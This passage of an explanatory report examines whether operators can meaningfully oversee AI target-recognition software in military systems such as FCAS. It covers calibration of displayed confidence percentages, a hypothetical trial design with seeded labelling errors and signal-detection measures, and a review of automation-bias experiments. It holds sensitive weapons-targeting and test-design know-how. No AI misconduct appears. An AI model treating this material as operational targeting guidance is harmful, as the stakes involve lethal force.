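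Hälterlein and Weber are therefore right to worry about the threshold for marking a vehicle, which the screenshot does not show. Two marked vehicles could be the only candidates in the area, or fifty more could fall just below the threshold.

### What 83 per cent means

Hälterlein and Weber argue that a figure such as 83 per cent could worsen automation bias because it suggests objectivity. The screenshot shows the figure but not how anyone reacts to it, so testing this claim requires evidence from operators. Participants at the October 2021 meeting also advised care with percentages, because some observers regard 80 per cent as high and others as low. The developers replied that operators would need thorough training in what the percentages mean.

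The screenshot as described does not show what the 83 per cent figure measures. It could mean that 83 per cent of past detections with this score were correct, which would be useful to know. Or it could be a raw score that rises as the object looks more like the SA-22s in the training images. The recognition model that Osswald and colleagues describe ends with a support vector machine, which calculates how far an object is from the boundary between two categories. Engineers have to convert that distance into a probability.

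Even a correct conversion becomes misleading when the base rate changes. Suppose the engineers calibrated the figure on test images, half of which showed SA-22s. On those images, a score of 83 per cent meant odds of 83 to 17, or about 4.9 to 1, that the object was an SA-22. In the area with 200 vehicles, the odds before anyone looks at the image are 10 to 190 instead of 1 to 1. Bayes' theorem combines the two:

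4.9 × 10/190 ≈ 0.26

Odds of 0.26 to 1 are a probability of about 20 per cent. Four out of five vehicles with this score would be something else, although the screen still displays 83 per cent. (The calculation assumes that missile trucks and other vehicles look much as they did in the test images.)

The interface could show a word instead of an exact percentage. Koch notes that military reporting procedures already define some of these words as ranges: "possibly" means under 30 per cent, "likely" 30 to 90 per cent, and "probable" over 90 per cent. These ranges avoid false precision but hide large differences. Both vehicles in the screenshot would be "likely" targets, and so would a vehicle with 31 per cent.

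Koch objects to numerical limits using the example of two civilians in every hundred attacks. His objection applies even more strongly to these bands. That example corresponds to a limit of 98 per cent, but his top band starts at 90. If an air force attacked objects with calibrated scores just above 90 per cent and nobody checked them, nearly ten in every hundred attacks would hit something other than the intended kind of target.

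The bands may be better suited to dividing work between the system and its operators. According to the FCAS Forum, the working group asked in October 2022 how a system could meaningfully hand doubtful cases over to people. The system could send every object in the middle band to an operator for a full check. People would still need to check some objects in the top band, since a badly calibrated score could put a farm lorry there.

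According to a legal point in the October 2021 minutes, rules of engagement will never set a clear percentage for confirming a target either. The person has to be sure, has to decide whether this means 70 or 80 per cent, and is legally responsible. The minutes do not name the speaker, but FCAS Forum's *Topics & Protocols* lists Helmut Aust, a professor of international law, among the participants. The minutes then record a comment from an operator's point of view that people always decide based on probability, even without AI, and can never be sure in fog or under stress. This weakens the objection to showing uncertainty at all, because removing the percentage would not make the target any more certain.

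If the rules set no percentage, the green tick beside "RoE" cannot simply mean that 83 per cent was enough. It might mean that the vehicle is outside a protected zone, that the orders permit attacks on SA-22s, or that the operator has already confirmed compliance. Koch's plan includes both an automatic check and the operator's own confirmation. The tick beside "SIGINT" could also mean different things, either that a radar signal matched or only that data was available. A critic can see from the screenshot alone that the designers could solve both problems with a few words.

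### Which objections survive the 2023 version

Hälterlein and Weber took the screenshot from the October 2021 material, so they were judging a mock-up. Newer evidence was available by 2024. The October 2022 minutes include screenshots of the software detecting Soviet-designed BMP and American-designed Stryker armoured vehicles, and Osswald and colleagues described a working program in 2023. Even so, most of the objections still apply in some form.

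| Objection | Evidence needed beyond the screenshot | Does it apply to the 2023 version? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking uses up the time that the AI saves | Number of detections, time for each check, deadline | Yes, because operators still need time to examine each detection and its explanation |
| The marked parts do not explain the label | Decisions on correct and incorrect labels, with and without the explanation | Yes, in a different form: a heatmap replaces the named parts but does not explain the model's processing either |
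| The scene is too simple | Results from crowded scenes | Partly: the screenshot has four detections, and there are military vehicles among civilian infrastructure, but the task involves no human targets |
| The threshold shifts errors from one kind to the other | None for the trade-off; error rates to measure its size | Yes, and Osswald and colleagues report neither a threshold nor error rates |
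| A percentage invites trust | Decisions by similar operators with and without the figure | Unclear, because Osswald and colleagues do not mention a displayed percentage |

Hälterlein and Weber also conclude, more broadly, that real control over AI-assisted targeting does not seem feasible even if armed forces give up the extra speed. They rely partly on theory, following the science and technology scholars Lucy Suchman and Donna Haraway in arguing that autonomy arises from the interaction between a person and a machine and does not belong to either separately. On this view, an operator's judgement is never fully independent of the software that selected and labelled the objects.

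A single screenshot can illustrate this argument but cannot prove it for every system. If operators in a demanding trial rejected nearly all the wrong labels, Hälterlein and Weber would have to explain why this did not count as control. They could reply that the software still selected which objects the operators saw. That reply would be reasonable if the trial had not also counted the targets and civilians that the software left unmarked.

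Their claim about responsibility is more modest and easier to defend. They consider it inappropriate to hold operators fully responsible for errors that the data, the threshold and the display helped to cause. If a commander in the example with 40 detections had ordered a decision on every object within five minutes, it would be unfair to blame the operator alone for a mistake among the 28 that nobody had time to check.

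### The developers' claims have the same limit

The developers also draw conclusions about people from a design. Koch writes that the design must allow the operator to query all technical information relevant to the targeting process. In *Responsible AI Implemented*, Koch and Keisinger want engineers to guarantee that human decision-makers always have "full superiority of information" over an opponent. Koch told Ethics and Armed Forces that for people to control a system as complex as FCAS, it must support their natural ability to perceive, act and decide.

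These aims are sensible, but a screenshot with an enlarged radar shows only that the designers pursued them, not that an operator would understand the target. Koch's confirmation dialogues are optional. In the example with 40 detections, the operator could have access to everything and still have no time to open most of it. People who know more than the enemy may still not know when their own software is wrong.

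Koch agrees with his critics that soldiers should not confirm recommendations just because they trust the system. Without results from operators, the two sides can only argue about whether a screen like this one would help soldiers judge the recommendations for themselves.

### A checklist for reading a static view

A screenshot, drawing or slide can still be useful to someone who asks the right questions about it. Colours and font sizes matter, but an expert Puscas interviewed said they are "not the place to start".

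1. When did the developers make the image, and does it show a mock-up or working software? Look for newer versions before criticising it.
2. How busy is the scene? Count the objects and ask for an image from the busiest minute of the same mission.
3. What has the software left out? Look for the number of objects below the threshold and a way to display them.
4. What does each number and symbol mean? For a percentage, ask which test images it comes from and how common the targets were in them. For a tick, ask what was checked and by whom.
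5. Can the operator see the evidence? Look for the original image, its age and the contribution of each sensor.
6. What can the operator choose? Compare the effort of approving and refusing, and look for an option for cases of doubt.
7. What happens after each choice, and what happens if the operator does nothing? The image cannot show this, so ask for the manual and a demonstration.
8. How many full checks are possible before the deadline? Divide the available time by the time for one check and compare the result with the number of detections. Without these figures, do not claim that the operator has enough time or too little.
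9. Which parts of the claim are about the screen, and which are about people? A reader can compare "the screen displays the radar" with the image. "The operator understands the target" needs evidence from operators.

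## Measuring control with operators at the screen

An operator simulation can provide evidence about people that a screenshot cannot, if its designers give the system a real chance of failing.

The US Department of Defense (DoD, 2024) requires its testers to evaluate whether users of AI-enabled systems can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. The requirement does not yet cover generative AI, so it excludes chat assistants built on language models. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the department's measures for people working with autonomous machines as not yet "comprehensive or mature". Testers therefore have to assemble their own method, but psychologists who study pilots and other operators have already developed most of its parts.

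In a hypothetical trial, an air force tests whether its drone operators can reject wrong recommendations from software that looks for missile trucks.

### Choosing and training the operators

The air force recruits 24 of the operators who will use the screen. DoD (2020) asked for tests during development with "actual operators performing end-to-end scenarios in a controlled environment". The testers should draw names at random from duty rosters, because a commander who picks the participants will probably send the best operators.

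Test participants should get the same training that operators will get in service. A case study in the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) describes an experienced drone operator who attacks armoured vehicles with a drone that can finish the attack by itself. It is only her third time using this technology in the field. If real operators will have that little practice, participants who have spent a month with the prototype will make the system look safer than it is.

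During training, operators get feedback on their decisions and see some of the software's typical mistakes. The test then uses new examples and gives no feedback, so that operators cannot learn the answers during it. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) divided an online word-puzzle experiment into the same two phases.

Before the main trial, all the operators judge some vehicles without a time limit, to show that they can recognise a missile truck at all.

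### Comparing work with and without the software

Each operator works through three missions, each under a different condition:

- Without AI, a plain frame marks each vehicle that needs a decision, and the operator judges it from the images and sensor data.
- With AI, the software adds a label and a percentage.
- With AI and explanations, the interface also highlights the parts of the vehicle that led to the label.

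The testers need runs without AI because people also mistake lorries for missile trucks unaided. Suppose a fifth of the operators confirm a lorry as a missile truck without AI, and half do so with a similar lorry that the software has wrongly labelled. The wrong label then adds about 30 percentage points to the error rate. Comparing the AI runs with and without explanations shows whether explanations help operators catch wrong labels or only make those labels more convincing.

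With the frames, operators don't have to search for the missile trucks. A separate task without frames measures how many trucks they can find by themselves, which matters because the German Air Force considered searching without help hopeless in the FCAS scenario.

Operators improve with practice and then get tired. If everyone started without AI, the AI conditions would benefit from the practice, so the testers use all six possible orders:

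| Operators | Mission A | Mission B | Mission C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | No AI | AI | AI and explanations |
| 5–8 | No AI | AI and explanations | AI |
| 9–12 | AI | No AI | AI and explanations |
| 13–16 | AI | AI and explanations | No AI |
| 17–20 | AI and explanations | No AI | AI |
| 21–24 | AI and explanations | AI | No AI |

Eight operators work on each mission under each condition, so an unusually hard mission or fatigue in the third hour affects all three conditions about equally. Even with a balanced order, an operator who has learned from the explanations to look for the radar may keep doing so after the explanations disappear. Benk and Miller avoided this problem by giving each of their 290 participants only one of five designs. That is feasible with lay people online, but few air forces could spare so many drone operators.

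One of their designs gave no recommendation and let participants explore the evidence and its uncertainties. An air force with enough operators could add this as a fourth condition, to test whether the software can help people without recommending a conclusion.

### Planting the errors

Each mission has 80 marked vehicles, half of them missile trucks. In both AI conditions, the software labels eight of the other vehicles as missile trucks and gets the rest right, so 10 per cent of its labels are wrong. A full check of one vehicle takes 25 seconds, so checking all 80 takes about 33 minutes. The mission lasts 45 minutes, which leaves operators about 12 minutes for radio messages and other work even if they check every vehicle.

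In service, the software might mislabel only one vehicle in a hundred. To present eight errors at that rate, the testers would need 800 vehicles and more than five hours of checking per mission, so they raise the error rate and state it in their results. The higher rate probably makes operators seem better at catching errors than they would be in service, since people are more alert to errors they meet often. The testers can measure this effect by giving another group a long mission with a single error near the end.

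Each operator should see a different set of errors drawn from a larger pool. Otherwise the trial covers only eight pictures, and the first participants may describe them to the others. DoD's 2024 manual requires test data that the developers have never seen, and the list of seeded errors should be protected in the same way. Operators get the same briefing they would get in service, including, for example, that the software is sometimes wrong. They learn about the seeded errors after the trial.

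Four more missile trucks drive through each mission without a frame or a label, so that the testers can also count omission errors.

### Fixing the pass mark first

A NATO research group has drafted model requirements for human control, which two British defence scientists, Boardman and McNeish, present in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. The requirements say that a system must give a trained person enough time to understand the situation, predict what the system will do, decide and act. The group left blanks for the numbers, so each project has to work out how much time is enough and how to test for it. Boardman and McNeish expect many of these tests to involve users in a live or simulated setting.

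Testers should set their standards before testing the first operator and leave a copy with someone outside the programme. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, and its owner can always defend it in hindsight as the best one possible. They were writing about the European Union's AI Act, which exempts military systems, but a weapons programme has at least as much incentive to adjust its standards after a disappointing result.

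In the invented trial, the system passes if operators confirm no more than 5 per cent of the wrongly labelled vehicles and refuse no more than 15 per cent of the real missile trucks. The testers apply the 5 per cent limit to the upper end of the margin of error, because a small trial can easily produce a good result by luck. They also plan how to count a decision that runs out of time and what to do if the simulator crashes.

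If the system fails a trial, the developers can change the interface, but the next trial needs new errors and preferably new operators. Langer and colleagues see it as an open question how often such tests should be repeated, for instance after software updates or changes of staff. They also warn that the tests are expensive and require people trained in empirical research. A checklist is much cheaper, but an item such as "the operator has been made aware of automation bias" can be true of someone who confirms every wrong label.

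### What to record

Suppose that one operator confirms two of the eight wrong labels, refuses five because the vehicle has pipes instead of missile tubes, and refuses one on a hunch. The testers record:

- **Commission errors:** the share of wrong recommendations that the operator acts on, here two of eight, or 25 per cent.
- **Omission errors:** the share of unmarked missile trucks that the operator fails to report. The testers compare this with the search task to see whether the frames have made operators less attentive to everything outside them.
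- **Justified refusals:** the share of wrong recommendations that the operator refuses for a valid reason, here five of eight, or 63 per cent. The testers ask for the reasons during a replay after the mission, because having to explain every refusal on the spot would discourage refusing.
- **Time per decision:** a confirmation after four seconds cannot rest on a 25-second check. The testers compare times for correct and wrong labels, since an operator who hesitates over the wrong ones may have noticed something even if he or she then confirms them.
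- **Checks opened:** the program logs which images and sensor records the operator opens and for how long. An open window does not prove that the operator read it, but an eye tracker can show whether he or she looked at it.

These measures describe what operators do. To find out what they understand, testers can freeze the simulation and ask questions, following the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley published in 1988. The freezes come at moments the operator cannot foresee, and the testers compare the answers with the true state of the simulation. The questions cover what is there, what it means and what will happen next:

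- Where is the nearest civilian vehicle?
- Which of the marked vehicles could shoot down the aircraft now?
- Where will the convoy be in two minutes?

If each question has four possible answers, someone who guesses every time will get about a quarter of them right, so 30 per cent is a very poor score.

SAGAT can change the behaviour that testers want to measure. An operator who has just answered a question about a vehicle's tracking history will probably open more tracking histories afterwards. Testers can avoid this by saving the freezes for an extra mission at the end. SAGAT also depends on memory. An operator may forget the convoy's exact position because the map always shows it, but that matters less than not knowing that the convoy is heading for the target.

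For workload, testers commonly use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire from the 1980s. After each mission, operators rate six factors from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how badly they think they performed. They then compare the factors in all 15 possible pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. A factor's weight is the number of times they choose it. For an operator who found the mission hectic, the calculation might be:

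| Factor | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Time pressure | 90 | 4 | 360 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Poor performance | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 1,130 |

1,130 ÷ 15 ≈ 75

No particular workload score marks the point of overload, so testers mostly compare scores between conditions. If the score falls from 75 without AI to 45 with it, but operators also open half as many checks, the work may have become easier because they stopped doing part of it.

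### Why stated trust cannot replace behaviour

A questionnaire would be much easier to run than a simulation, but it measures only how much operators trust the software and feel in control of it, not whether their trust is calibrated. The European Defence Agency working group defines calibrated trust as trust that corresponds to how trustworthy the system is. Two operators may both rate their trust at six out of seven, even though one confirmed one wrong label and the other confirmed seven wrong labels.

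*NIMBUS* is a Fraunhofer FKIE study for the German armed forces on controlling several kinds of drones from one interface. Its framework for meaningful human control is based on trust, involvement and situation awareness. It lists questionnaires and other self-report measures for these, with their reliability. A reliable questionnaire gives consistent results, but operators can be consistently wrong about how carefully they check. Fraunhofer FKIE suggests operator studies next, focusing on usability, workload, situation awareness and confidence in automation. A count of the machine errors that operators catch would be a useful addition.

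Self-reports are more useful when testers can check them. Testers can ask operators how sure they are of each decision and compare the answers with the results. About nine in ten of the decisions that operators call 90 per cent certain should be correct. If only six in ten are, the operators are badly overconfident.

### Separating good judgement from readiness to confirm

An operator can catch more missile trucks by getting better at recognising them or by confirming vehicles more readily. Signal detection theory separates the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) also apply it to the oversight of software in general in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes the overseer's job as looking for signs of a risk or a malfunction, and notes that people can miss these signs because of poor attention, motivation or training.

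The calculation needs two rates. H is the share of real targets that operators confirm, and F is the share of non-targets that they confirm. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.90) is 1.28, because 90 per cent of the area under the curve lies below that point. The formulas are:

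d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The sensitivity, d′, measures how well operators tell targets from other objects. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains it as the distance between two bell curves, one for targets and one for everything else. When d′ is 0, operators cannot tell the two kinds of object apart. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence operators want before they confirm. They favour neither answer when c is 0, confirm readily when it is negative, and hold back when it is positive.

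Suppose that a pilot trial collects decisions on 100 missile trucks and 100 other vehicles in each of two conditions:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missile trucks confirmed (H) | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Other vehicles confirmed (F) | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| z(H) | 1.28 | 1.64 |
| z(F) | −0.84 | −0.39 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.12 | 2.03 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.22 | −0.63 |

Operators with AI confirm 95 per cent of missile trucks instead of 90, as the supplier could truthfully advertise, but they also confirm 15 more of every hundred other vehicles. They say "hostile" more often but are no better at telling missile trucks from other vehicles. Operators without AI could get almost the same result by requiring less evidence before they say "hostile". With their d′ of 2.12 and a c of −0.63, they would confirm about 95 per cent of missile trucks and 33 per cent of other vehicles. Benk and Miller found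 a similar shift in their puzzle experiment, with no significant change in accuracy.

The evidence for a change in c is stronger than the evidence for a change in d′. If all the decisions are independent, the standard error is about 0.33 for the change in d′ and 0.17 for the change in c. The fall of 0.09 in d′ could easily be chance, and the software might even have improved discrimination somewhat. The shift of 0.41 in c is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real.

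The formulas assume that both bell curves have the same width, which testers should check where they have enough data. They also fail when an operator confirms all of the targets or none of the non-targets, because z is then infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of confirmations and 1 to the number of vehicles, so that 12 out of 12 becomes 12.5 out of 13, or 0.96.

No single value of c is right for every mission. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) shows how to calculate the best threshold from the operator's sensitivity, the share of objects that are targets, and the costs and benefits of each outcome. If only the two kinds of mistake have a cost, the best criterion is:

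c = ln[(non-targets ÷ targets) × (cost of a wrong confirmation ÷ cost of a missed target)] ÷ d′

If both mistakes are equally bad, the best c is 0 when half the vehicles are targets. When 10 of 200 vehicles are missile trucks and the operators have to judge all 200, the best c is ln(19) ÷ 2.12, or about 1.39. Operators should then confirm only very clear cases, even though this means confirming only 37 per cent of the missile trucks. A trial in which half the vehicles are targets may therefore make operators more willing to confirm than they should be in an area with few targets. Deciding how bad each mistake is relative to the other is a moral and military judgement, which commanders should make before the trial, with legal advice.

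Testers can also apply the same formulas to the software's advice. H is then the share of correct advice that operators accept, and F the share of wrong advice they accept. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) explains that a negative c here means that someone tends to accept advice whatever its quality. This tendency can make people more accurate overall if the AI is better at the task than they are.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of control. In the main trial, the software labels 72 of 80 vehicles correctly. An operator who accepted every label without looking would be right 90 per cent of the time but catch none of the eight errors.

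### How much a small trial can prove

Even a perfect result leaves some doubt. If operators let through a share p of wrong recommendations, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with such a result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 100 independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3 per cent.

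Decisions by the same person are not independent. Someone who never opens the tracking history will probably miss several errors for the same reason. In each AI condition, 24 operators decide on eight seeded errors each, which makes 192 decisions. If the correlation between decisions by the same operator is 0.2, the testers divide this number by the design effect:

1 + (8 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.4

192 ÷ 2.4 = 80

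Because the 192 decisions are correlated, they carry about as much information as 80 independent ones. With no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/80, or about 3.8 per cent. Ignoring the correlation would put the limit too low, at 1.6 per cent.

| Trial | Decisions on seeded errors | Equivalent independent trials | Upper limit with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 operators, 8 errors each | 192 | 80 | 3.8% |
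| 24 operators, 16 errors each | 384 | 96 | 3.1% |
| 48 operators, 8 errors each | 384 | 160 | 1.9% |
| 90 operators, 8 errors each | 720 | 300 | 1.0% |

Adding operators helps much more than adding errors per operator. With 24 operators and a correlation of 0.2, even unlimited errors per operator would be equivalent to only 120 independent trials, which gives an upper limit of 2.5 per cent. If nobody fails, the testers cannot estimate the correlation from their own results, so they have to take it from an earlier trial or show the limit for several plausible values.

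With no failures, the system in the invented trial meets its limit of 5 per cent. A single failure in 80 independent trials would raise the upper limit on the estimated failure rate to almost 6 per cent, and the system would fail. Even a fairly good system would probably fail this test. If operators really let through 3 per cent of wrong recommendations, which is within the limit, the chance of no failures in 80 trials is only about 9 per cent. An air force that wants to give such a system a fair chance has to run a larger trial, because lowering the standard afterwards would defeat the purpose of fixing it in advance.

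The limit also applies only to errors like the seeded ones. Eighty trials with lorries provide little evidence about a hijacked radar signal or a label that jumps from one vehicle to another.

### Faults that spoil a test

If the software in a test is wrong every third time, operators soon learn to ignore it. They will refuse most of its wrong recommendations, but this shows only that they distrust unreliable software. The real software may be reliable enough to make them careless.

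A test made up mostly of obvious errors, such as the school bus labelled as a missile launcher, is just as misleading. Two or three obvious ones are enough to find operators who do not look at all, and the others should take a proper check to catch. Testers can try the errors on a few experts beforehand and replace any that everyone spots within two seconds.

Operators may also expect the errors, because they have heard about the trial or because every tenth label is wrong. The invitation should not call the trial a test of automation bias. The first seeded error is especially valuable because the operator has no reason yet to be suspicious. If 10 of the 24 operators catch their first error and 23 catch their eighth, the average overstates how well operators would do on an ordinary day on which the software makes only one mistake.

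Refusing a strike must have a downside for the operator, or the safest way to look responsible is to refuse whenever in doubt. Besides a superior who is waiting for the strike, the scenario can include a missile truck that, if spared, shoots at the aircraft that follow. The 15 per cent limit on refusals of real targets detects excessive caution in the results but puts no pressure on the operator during the mission.

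Developers know the system too well to be test subjects. They can help find bugs in the simulator before the trial, but they should stay out of the room while the operators work, because an operator who hesitates over a label may get the answer from a designer's expression.

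## What operator experiments have found, and how far the results carry over

Researchers have published only a few experiments in which people work with AI on something like a targeting task, and the results seem to contradict each other. Australian cadets took little notice of the software's labels. Members of the public changed nearly a quarter of their answers after receiving advice. German soldiers did much better with an AI tool than without one, although the tool got both trick questions wrong. Someone could pick whichever experiment would reassure or alarm a parliament, so it matters what the participants had to do.

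### Where the automation-bias findings come from

Psychologists began to study automation bias in the 1990s, often with simulated cockpits. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 1999 that people with a reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it failed to flag (omission errors) and followed its wrong recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted them (commission errors). Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the evidence in 2010 and concluded that the bias affects both experts and beginners, in teams and individually, and that training does not prevent it.

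Later research has qualified these findings. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) point out in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that earlier experiments tended to use small American samples and rarely involved military tasks. Researchers now also study the opposite of automation bias, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even though it is better than their own judgement. According to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), people make significantly more automation bias errors when the software is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Better software can therefore make operators less likely to catch its remaining mistakes.

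### Cadets who took little notice of the labels

In August and September 2024, a military ethics laboratory (MERLIN) at the University of New South Wales in Canberra tested whether AI labels on a video change decisions to shoot. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues describe the experiments in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*.

The participants were 81 trainee officers, only four of whom had combat experience. Each played a gunner who operated a remote weapon from a shelter and protected colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In one set of clips, a stranger appeared on the screen and took out a rifle or a camera; in another, it was a gun or a phone. The trainees had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. They moved a crosshair with a mouse and either clicked to shoot or let the clip end after about 20 seconds.

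Each participant watched 12 clips. The researchers had labelled four correctly and four wrongly, and left four unlabelled. In the first round, 54 cadets saw clear footage and decided correctly in 78.6 per cent of cases with a correct label, 78.2 per cent with no label and 75.9 per cent with a wrong one.

The researchers suspected that the footage was so clear that the cadets didn't need the labels, so they darkened and blurred it for another 27 cadets. The overall share of correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 per cent, but the labels still had no statistically significant effect. These cadets did slightly better with wrong labels (72.2 per cent) than with correct ones (69.4 per cent) or none (66.7 per cent).

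The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of labels. In the blurred round, the cadets made 108 decisions with each kind of label, so the difference between any two kinds has a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points either way. Wrong labels could have misled one cadet in twelve without producing a detectable difference.

A more serious limit is that half of the labels were wrong. With only two options, a weapon or a harmless object, a label that is right half the time contains no information, so the cadets were right to ignore it. Many of them said that they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. The experiment therefore shows how cadets treat unreliable software, but gives little evidence of how they would treat software that is right 99 times in a hundred. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest making the labels 80 per cent reliable in future experiments.

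They also report that decisions in the clear footage were correct 96.1 per cent of the time when the right action was to hold fire and 68.9 per cent when it was to shoot, and infer that the cadets hesitated to pull the trigger. But half the clips showed a weapon, so these two rates would average 82.5 per cent, well above the 77.6 per cent they report overall. The figures fit if, instead, 96.1 per cent of the decisions to hold fire and 68.9 per cent of the decisions to shoot were correct. In that case, the cadets shot about 94 per cent of the armed people and about 42 per cent of the unarmed ones.

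The researchers' statistical model supports this reading. For a stranger in military clothing with a wrong label, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94 per cent if the stranger held a rifle and 32 per cent if it was a camera. The camera had an unusual shape, and many cadets probably took it for a weapon. The cadets were usually confident in their decisions, even when they were wrong.

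A gunner who shoots two in five unarmed people is a poor fail-safe with or without AI. This matters more for human control than the labels' lack of effect, and testers would miss it if they only compared one kind of label with another.

### Advice about enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger experiment online, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft in seven or ten seconds each, with some of the features partly or completely hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still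 in testing.

The participants changed 23 per cent of their answers, more often in the harder rounds and slightly less often if they had done well during practice. With advice from an AI, the predicted share of changed answers was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 per cent for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

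Changing an answer could be correct, because half the advice was right. Participants also did little better than chance in the five practice rounds, averaging 2.65 correct answers when guessing would give 2.5. Following the advice would not make someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart less accurate, so the experiment is weak evidence about operators who can tell them apart.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were also aged 25 or under and had been to university. According to the paper's summary tables, the cadets changed 14 per cent of their answers and the public 23 per cent. The text gives lower rates, 6.5 and 11.6 per cent, but the ratio is similar. The cadets also took account of how well tested the adviser was, changing 8.5 per cent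 of their answers for a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent for one still in testing. The public changed between 11 and 12 per cent for both. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that military education and experience with AI can give people better calibrated trust, though they admit they cannot prove the cause. If they are right, Parasuraman and Manzey were too pessimistic about training. A simpler explanation is that the cadets had better reason to rely on their own judgement, because they got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public. Another difference is that the public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true of the first answer but less obviously true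 of the decision to accept an AI's advice.

The cadets' sensitivity to testing also has a drawback. In the experiment, the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so the cadets were responding to a claim they could not check. In service, such trust is well calibrated only if the claim is accurate, and a manufacturer that exaggerated its test results would make careful operators less cautious.

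### Analysts working against the clock

The experiment that showed the clearest benefit from AI tested intelligence analysis, a step before the decision to strike. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave 29 German soldiers 50 news articles about the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria. About a third of the articles were useful, a third mentioned the attack only in passing, and a third were distractions. The soldiers had 25 minutes to answer a commander's questions and another five to judge how likely various statements were.

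Fourteen of the soldiers could use a language-model tool that answered questions, summarised articles and marked names and places. The other fifteen had an ordinary keyword search. Seven experienced analysts supplied the reference answers, working without AI or a time limit and taking almost four hours on average.

The soldiers with AI scored 18.2 points, and those without it scored 11.5. The AI group's probability estimates were also closer to the experts'. The tool helped most with short factual questions, such as how many people the attack had injured, and made no significant difference on questions that required an argument. It did not make the soldiers more confident in their assessments.

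The two trick questions matter most for human control. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the gas attack, when none had. The other asked for signs of a conventional explosion without poison gas, and the correct answer could be that there were none. The tool answered both wrongly because it always found some passage that seemed to fit. Nitzl and colleagues do not say how many soldiers repeated these answers. An analyst who did could give a commander a false account of who was fighting, and the commander's approval screen would not show the error.

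The study suggests that AI can help people get through material they would not otherwise have time to read. But it covers one topic and a small group, and the soldiers made no decision about a target. One of its four authors works for the German AI company Aleph Alpha.

| Participants | Task | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 Australian cadets | Shoot a person on video or hold fire | Labels had no significant effect | Half the labels were wrong |
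| 9,000 adults in nine countries | Classify aircraft, then receive advice | They changed 23% of their answers | Most could hardly do the task |
| 236 West Point cadets | The same | They changed 14% of their answers, and more for a well-tested adviser | They were better at the task than the public |
| 29 German soldiers | Answer questions from 50 articles in 30 minutes | 18.2 points with AI, 11.5 without | No targeting decision |

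### Why the results differ

The amount of help people need explains part of the difference. The Australian cadets had 20 seconds to look at one person, and some complained that this was too long. The German soldiers had about half a minute per article. People rely more on software when they could not do the job without it, and the German Air Force said this about finding missile trucks in the FCAS scenario. The situation of the Ethical AI Demonstrator's operator is therefore probably closer to that of the German soldiers than that of the Australian cadets.

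People who are confident in what they see are less likely to follow advice, whether it is good or bad. This confidence would help a cadet reject the label "rifle" on a camera, but it would also stop a cadet who mistakes the camera for a rifle from accepting a correct label. In the blurred round, cadets said in 24.5 per cent of cases that a correct label had negatively affected their decision. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues think these cadets had probably misjudged the scene and saw the label as contradicting their judgement.

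Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that how often the software is wrong matters at least as much. None of these experiments tested people using software that is nearly always right, which is the kind armed forces hope to buy.

Experience with AI can make operators more or less inclined to trust it. If the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found also applies to individuals as they learn, a one-day introduction to AI could move a sceptical operator towards overconfidence. But they compared different people at one time, so they cannot show how a course would change any one person.

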